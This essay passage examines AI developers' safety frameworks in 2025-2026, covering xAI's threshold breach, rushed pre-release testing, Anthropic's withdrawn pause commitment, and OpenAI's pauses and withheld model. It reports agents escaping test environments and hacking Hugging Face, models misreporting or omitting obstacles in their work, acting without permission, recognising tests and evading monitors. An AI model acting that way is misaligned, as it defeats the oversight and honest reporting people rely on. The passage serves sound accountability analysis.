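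xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A result just under the limit could be a coincidence, or xAI could have adjusted the model until it passed. Adjusting it would be fine if the model had become more honest in general, and much less so if it had only got better at the test. A single score can't settle this.

xAI looks like the worst offender of the three partly because it wrote down a number. Anyone can compare 71.9 with 50, while the cases against OpenAI and Google depend on how to interpret phrases in their frameworks. A count of broken rules would penalise the companies with the clearest ones, and a company with no framework, such as DeepSeek, would have a perfect record.

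xAI, however, went ahead with the release despite having a clear numerical threshold. The experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure for deciding about deployment after a threshold was breached, and nobody with defined authority to make that decision. They judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

In each dispute, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant, and chose an interpretation that allowed the release. No outside body could rule on the question first. A company can also avoid a breach by changing the rule in advance, and a compliance record would not list that change as a violation. Anthropic did this with its promise to pause, and the index's experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises.

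### How much time testers get

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI go back to 2024, when employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3, a later reasoning model, had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had up to six months.

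When OpenAI revised its risk framework to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

This is a reasonable answer for some tests. Once researchers have built a set of hacking challenges, a computer can run a new model through thousands of attempts overnight and mark the results. Testers who needed a month to do that by hand in 2023 would need less time now. A small update to a model may also need less testing than a new model.

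Automation saves much less time on tests that depend on people. Volunteers in an uplift trial need time to attempt the task, and an expert looking for unexpected behaviour has to follow up each strange result. These tests have also become rare. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial in OpenAI's published reports since the one on GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI may have decided that it no longer learns much from such trials. But if it has dropped the slow tests to save time, the schedule is shorter because it covers less, not because automation has made the same testing faster.

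By July 2026 outside groups were describing similar pressure across the industry. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached its request limit and could not finish a large evaluation before launch.

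These accounts are hard to weigh because the testers were anonymous and the article doesn't specify which companies cut their time or how many groups were affected. The survey figures in the table, two to three weeks, are longer than the "days" in these accounts, but they are for the tester who had the longest continuous access to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Others may have had much less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also confirmed that they capped how much outside testers could use the models, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers.

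Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the short testing windows on the testers' dependence on the companies. Developers give access voluntarily, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". A group that complains publicly about too little time risks being denied access next time. If Chan is right, published complaints probably understate the problem.

Outside tests depend on testers' staff and money as well as developers' schedules. METR did not test GPT-5.5 before its release because it lacked the staff and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Good tests have also become expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious flaws that nobody had yet made public. Even with more time before launch, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each,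 in competition with the governments of Russia and North Korea.

Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong period to focus on. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that a capable, misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. A company that moved its most careful testing earlier could shorten the final round without becoming less safe. METR's longer assessment at OpenAI, which covers automated AI research and loss of control, is a step in this direction because it runs on a regular schedule and doesn't depend on a launch. OpenAI has also said it will let some outside evaluators work inside the company (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, December 2026).

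The number of days is therefore a poor measure on its own. It would be more informative to know whether testers completed their planned tests and, if not, whether the launch date moved. Developers rarely publish either piece of information.

### Other explanations for a poor record

These disputes are a biased sample. The Midas Project looks for violations, and nobody publishes an equally thorough list of releases in which a developer kept its promises. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often leaders abandon their rules when a launch is at stake.

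The grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's index provide some evidence of routine compliance. They list published results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. In each case the developer tested for several dangers, described its methods and stated its conclusions about the risk. This took a good deal of work, and companies without frameworks, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, published almost nothing comparable. But many of the conclusions placed a model below a threshold, so they required no delay.

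If a developer follows its own rules and delays a launch because of a bad test result, the public may never know unless the company had already announced a date. Companies also have commercial and security reasons not to disclose what they found. Even the results they do publish can be incomplete. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven AI systems and found that most developers reported tests of the model either with or without its safeguards, but not both. A missing result might mean that the developer never ran the test or that it chose not to publish the result.

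These are good reasons not to treat every gap in the record as a broken promise, but they are a weaker defence of the three disputed releases. xAI published the 71.9% score itself, and OpenAI admitted in its own report that its safeguards might seem to fall short. Unpublished evidence could plausibly clear only Google, which could have released any such evidence when The Midas Project asked for it.

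Developers could remove much of this uncertainty with little effort. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done to meet each one. Anthropic wrote the page itself, but critics can check its specific claims. A similar page for each release could list the main tests and their dates, any tests the company skipped, and whether the results changed the launch date.

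An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 to check whether they have met the law's requirements, including those on their safety frameworks. Auditors will see unredacted documents, and their pay may not depend on their findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

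Such audits would probably have caught xAI's breach and could have established when Google ran its extra tests. They may help less when the rules themselves are weak. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework it wrote for California's law would probably pass the company, because the framework requires so little.

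## Anthropic's pause commitment and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had led to a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, has published a long account of how the promise affected the company internally.

### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, which the company named an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models"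 if it became able to build a model before it had the matching safeguards.

The policy always had an exception, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces through its versions. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Because several rivals were close behind Anthropic, this situation was always plausible.

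Anthropic's staff described the promise more firmly. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects these exchanges and the replies to them. Hubinger has since said he was claiming only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and many staff had given a "much more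 ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and said he was among those who had shown poor judgement.

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of the main aims. He wanted companies to work faster on their safeguards, to test rules that lawmakers could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had told him much the same for years. So people close to the policy understood its central promise differently, and outsiders mostly heard the stronger version.

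### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, except for narrow promises to delay that remain in an appendix. It moved the company's most demanding security standard, protection against theft of a model by a state, from Anthropic's own duties to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed an early threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached that threshold, the old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks.

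Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had, but Williams and Freund point out that it reversed its starting position for future ones. It now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals do better or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The second reason was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety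 rules. The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the higher levels of protection alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while "competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the promise with the Risk Reports described earlier and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme find together. Another is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also discuss in its Risk Reports any gap between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry.

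### How a public goal moved the company

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and began pushing for the change a month later. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He therefore has several reasons to think that the old policy had failed and that the company was right to replace it, so his criticisms of the old version deserve some caution. His praise for the old version is more persuasive, because it makes the change harder for him to justify.

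Most of that praise concerns the protection against jailbreaks that Anthropic switched on in May 2025. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives help it has been trained to refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons much harder. Its researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send to the model and what it sends back. Karnofsky says they did so largely because of the policy.

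Once researchers had a working filter, deploying it involved much of the company. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and fast enough to run all the time, and update those systems whenever researchers improved a filter. Staff had to answer customers who complained that the filters blocked harmless requests, and decide which of those asking for exemptions qualified. Anthropic also had to make sure that other companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters.

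The people responsible for these steps had different managers and priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. If one department had made the filters its lowest priority, attackers could have exploited the gap. Karnofsky thinks this normally happens when only some people care about a safety measure.

He credits the difference to common knowledge. Everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it, and knew that their colleagues knew this too. Even a busy engineer who wasn't worried about biological weapons could see that neglecting the filters would cause trouble. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the protection, and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, advised the teams on what the standard required. Anyone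 whose decision endangered the goal could expect objections, and the dispute could go to senior management.

It also helped that Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Staff had to gather information from many teams to write it, which showed them where the protection was weakest. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Leaders could still approve the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

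Anthropic has kept the filters despite commercial pressure. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reprinted, Dario Amodei said that rivals advertise their looser limits on biology to win customers from Anthropic, and that biologists joke about how much Claude refuses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. A goal that everyone supports can get many departments to cooperate, but someone still has to check that the result works.

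The effort on security had more mixed results. Anthropic limited how quickly data could leave its network, which makes model weights harder to steal because they are very large files. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet, but staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Anthropic probably met without the new limits. He also worries that the company neglected dull, general security work because it focused on a few measures the policy emphasised.

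### When the next target was out of reach

The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much harder to meet because staff generally expected them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

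Karnofsky found that the earlier urgency and focus had gone, despite how demanding the new target was. Teams could either pursue long shots that would probably waste their time or make ordinary improvements and hope that the thresholds were further off than they looked.

The effect on evaluation was more worrying. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would call for a pause or a slowdown, which Karnofsky says could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic ever made an unreasonable judgment, but he felt the pressure himself.

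Outsiders cannot check that, though they have seen how much judgement was involved when Anthropic had to decide, in early 2026, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had already reached the maximum useful score on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was poor evidence about the level of risk in any case. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field of research since its release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had also supported the release while warning that Anthropic's process was "breaking down". One miscounted answer does not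 prove bias, but 16 opinions are weak evidence for a decision like this, and people under pressure could easily interpret them in whatever way suited them.

A strict rule can make the evidence less reliable before any executive sees it. The more a company stands to lose when a model crosses a threshold, the more reason its staff have to find that the model is still below it. This danger is different from that of a leader overruling a bad test result.

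Karnofsky concludes that a public safety target should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A target is ambitious if the company would not reach it by carrying on as usual, and achievable if the people who have to do the work think they can do it. It is robustly beneficial if it would still be worth the effort after circumstances change, and worth more than other safety work the same people could do. The jailbreak target was ambitious and achievable, but Karnofsky is unsure that it justified all the attention it got. The later targets were not achievable, and he compares them to aiming for a world record in a 5K, which gives him a slower time than aiming for a personal record. For each goal in the Roadmap, staff asked who would have to do the work, whether those people thought it was possible, and when the company might regret having promised it.

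This is sensible management advice, but it changes the purpose of the targets. Anthropic based the old targets on an estimate of what would keep the risk low, whereas it bases the new ones partly on what it can achieve. A model could be too dangerous for any safeguard that a company can put in place in time. Anthropic says governments should in that case impose stricter rules on everyone, but the Roadmap cannot make them do so.

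Karnofsky's evidence also comes from a time when missing the target could, at least formally, have stopped a launch. He thinks people were motivated instead by wanting to avoid public embarrassment, annoyed bosses and bad performance reviews, all of which can still follow from missing a nonbinding goal. He may be right, since he never saw staff sacrifice everything else to the safety goals. But one success under the old policy can't show whether staff would have made the same effort without the threat of a stopped launch, and he accepts that this is an open question.

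### What the critics think was lost

Critics complained that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few wanted the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think the old policy was unworkable, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for saying so in advance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepted that the promise had played some part in recruitment but disputed the last charge, saying the intention had been to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

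If even part of this is right, Anthropic benefited from the promise for over two years and withdrew it before making the main sacrifice it called for, which makes its next promise less valuable. The main penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is that people get angry, and Karnofsky argues that they should judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against it. Mowshowitz objects that this would remove the only enforcement there was. Habryka no longer thinks the company should use the word "commit" for anything in its policy.

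Critics also feared the effect on other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Some rivals have weakened similar promises, but Anthropic can't be the cause in every case, since OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months earlier. Karnofsky replies that no frontier developer was going to pause for long on its own because of such a policy, and that abandoning the promise at the last possible moment would have set a worse example.

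Under the old policy, a particular ability could act as a trigger. Chris Painter of METR said in TIME that without one, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

The AI policy writers Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that frontier models cost so much to train that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not spend billions on a model that the developer might then shelve for altruistic reasons. They expected the policies to last only as long as company leaders wanted them to. Anthropic's withdrawal fits their prediction but does not show that their explanation was right. Anthropic says that it would have lost its influence over safety if it had stopped alone, and a company that sincerely believed this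 would have made the same decision as one that was thinking of its investors.

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the views are their own. Their opinion of version 3.0 was negative at first but improved as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they prefer. Although they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they think the change makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing such risks in a Risk Report will cause much less alarm than breaking a promise would have.

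They also list some easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. This criticism is hard to answer because both promises would have been achievable by Karnofsky's own standard, so the problem with impossible targets does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

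### How the replacement has worked so far

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to be more honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer meant a pause. Anthropic had published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, in October 2025, and it published its first full Risk Report along with version 3.0. The second, a 186-page report published in August 2026, gives his theory some support. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Besides the gap in its classifiers, it disclosed that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and that agents without monitoring or restrictions had had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, changed his mind about these reports partly because Anthropic had disclosed so much that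 it could have withheld. But none of the overall estimates rose above "low", so whether Anthropic would publish a higher one is still untested.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would weaken that main reason. The researchers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would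 suppose.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. That reflects well on the company, though reviewers who need permission to publish are not fully independent.

In a deeper investigation that followed, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already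 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The dispute over thresholds continued after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. Crossing a threshold now has milder consequences for Anthropic, but it can still trigger extra duties, which gives the company some reason to set thresholds high. Readers can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

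By the time METR's October review came out, Anthropic had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It has named the consultancy Accenture as the first of these evaluators and will pay it directly. Six METR staff are to get similar access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that outside evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

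On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. It also accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* linked the accusation about pledges to the withdrawal of the pause commitment. It also noted that Anthropic had told investors that a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, could give it a competitive advantage.

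At least 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to go faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of agreement about what Anthropic should have done.

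Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin a month earlier, in the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted. He defended the new policy as necessary flexibility and argued that a careful company influences its rivals far more if it is at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The best example is its delay of the Mythos models. Anthropic first had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against their use for hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that the listed decisions were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

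Anthropic slowed down again that summer, after its models escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that the company paused some evaluations while it added monitoring, and Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that the company also reported slowing its reinforcement learning. Hermle and Leicht's theory would not predict this much restraint from a company that had just withdrawn its commitment to pause. In both cases, though, Anthropic's leaders were responding to a danger they could already see, and they decided for themselves how long to wait.

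## OpenAI's ignored warnings, pauses and withheld model in 2026

OpenAI's leaders also slowed down in 2026 when they could see a danger, but only after rejecting a warning about it. Between July and November they paused training twice, delayed one model and withheld another just before a developer conference. Journalists have seen some of the internal messages, and OpenAI has published dates for most of the later decisions, so we can compare how its executives responded to unwelcome news before and after an accident.

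### The emails

Months before the accident, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and described them in an article that DT Next also carried. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly each time.

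The messages are good evidence that executives knew of the concern. The wider pattern is less certain because it rests on accounts from anonymous staff, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster on security. His published reply did not dispute the emails.

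OpenAI's executives reportedly responded to the concern by citing the schedule, not by saying that the risk was small or that existing checks covered it. Either of those answers could have been reasonable, because executives at a large company hear many worries and can't know in advance which will come true. Testers had complained since 2024 that OpenAI gave them too little time, and in this case the schedule also affected how closely anyone watched the tests.

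The employees had little in writing to support them. The Preparedness Framework imposed duties during development only at its Critical level, and OpenAI had rated its best public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved, although the framework gives the chief executive the final say on releases.

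### The July break-in

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI has not named. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since shut down. Nobody had told the agents to attack these companies, and OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had been working together for months beforehand (Fortune, 2026).

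OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. The emails make this explanation less convincing, since at least two employees had thought the missing monitoring serious enough to raise with top executives, but it may still have been an honest technical mistake.

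OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI ran it itself and built the system after learning what to look for. Still, 30 hours would have given staff ample time to stop the agents.

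OpenAI also believes that the safeguards already on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in. If so, its leaders already had the technology to prevent it. They had protected some of the company's own tests less heavily than customers' use of the models, even though testers often remove a model's restrictions to see what it can do.

Outside security researchers got a similar response. In July the company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have focused more on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and frequent critic, blamed very bad security and sloppy training,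 but added that other AI companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation.

### The Astra pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also happened around this time.

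The results that pointed to Critical hacking ability in Astra came during this period. When OpenAI announced them on 7 August, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

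OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the first worrying result. The pause was short but not necessarily careless, because a great many engineers worked on the new controls. However, OpenAI was writing the requirements during the pause and also judged when it had met them.

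OpenAI published some encouraging results before the release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July break-in, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

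The UK government's AI Security Institute published less comforting results on 28 September, 25 days after customers first got GPT-6 Astra. In its study, the model misbehaved more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The two sets of tests put the models in different situations, so both results could be correct. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour behind its last accident without fixing a broader tendency. Its leaders waited for better evidence, but much of that evidence came from their own staff and concerned a failure they already knew about.

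### The second halt

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new safeguards. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, it cut off internet access for training and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found new flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

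Monitoring worked much better this time. The system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, whereas in July the company took a week to find out. This is the clearest sign that the summer's spending on safeguards had some effect.

OpenAI's review of past activity found other cases of unauthorised internet access that its monitoring had missed. In October METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

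### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI announced on 28 September, while training was still on hold, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's annual developer conference began the next day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had got worse in two areas. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, and it tended to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in some tests the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It was better than earlier models in other respects.

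The Times reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the decision. Jain explained the decision in public, but the news reports attribute it only to the company. Altman may have made it himself, accepted a recommendation or left it to someone else. His role matters because a chief executive who personally gives up a launch shows more commitment than one who never hears of the problem.

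No capability threshold seems to have required the decision. Jain spoke of a trade-off and an "extremely high bar" for models that reach users, which suggests that leaders had some discretion and used it cautiously. Choosing caution is a better sign of commitment than obeying a rule, but it is less dependable, since leaders could use the same discretion to release the next model.

OpenAI lost the October launch in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and had to admit the problem just when developers were paying most attention. Reece, a software developer, expected the news to disappoint people whom Anthropic had already attracted with the price and quality of its Opus 5.5 model. But OpenAI had many other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it was promising more than 20 launches at the conference.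 It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series. The decision therefore hurt OpenAI, but much less than it would have hurt a company with no other recent model.

### Its replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after withholding its predecessor. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

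That is worryingly similar to one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have found the fault much milder in the new model, or thought it mattered less now that the model stayed within its authorised tasks. Without a numerical limit, though, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had become more tolerant of the fault.

Other results made the good scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was also easier to jailbreak at first, which OpenAI partly corrected by changing what the model refuses. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models are getting better at spotting tests and are taking on riskier tasks. He seems right that a good score is weaker evidence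 when the model may have recognised the test.

The model was also the first OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, and it kept the Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI added monitoring and limited the least restricted version to a smaller group of approved users. Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting the unflattering results plainly, but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

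### The reviews OpenAI added

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra, divides a model's development into research, employee use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During research, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The model's own alignment becomes more important as it gains wider access.

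A review of this kind would have helped the two employees who sent the emails. They could have argued that tests without proper monitoring failed a written requirement, instead of asking executives to accept a delay as a favour. The review also adds a checkpoint much earlier than release, and the July accident showed that OpenAI needed one at that stage.

The arrangement still leaves OpenAI's leaders a lot of freedom. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee, so the group might not see every one. OpenAI also both runs the reviews and sets the launch dates.

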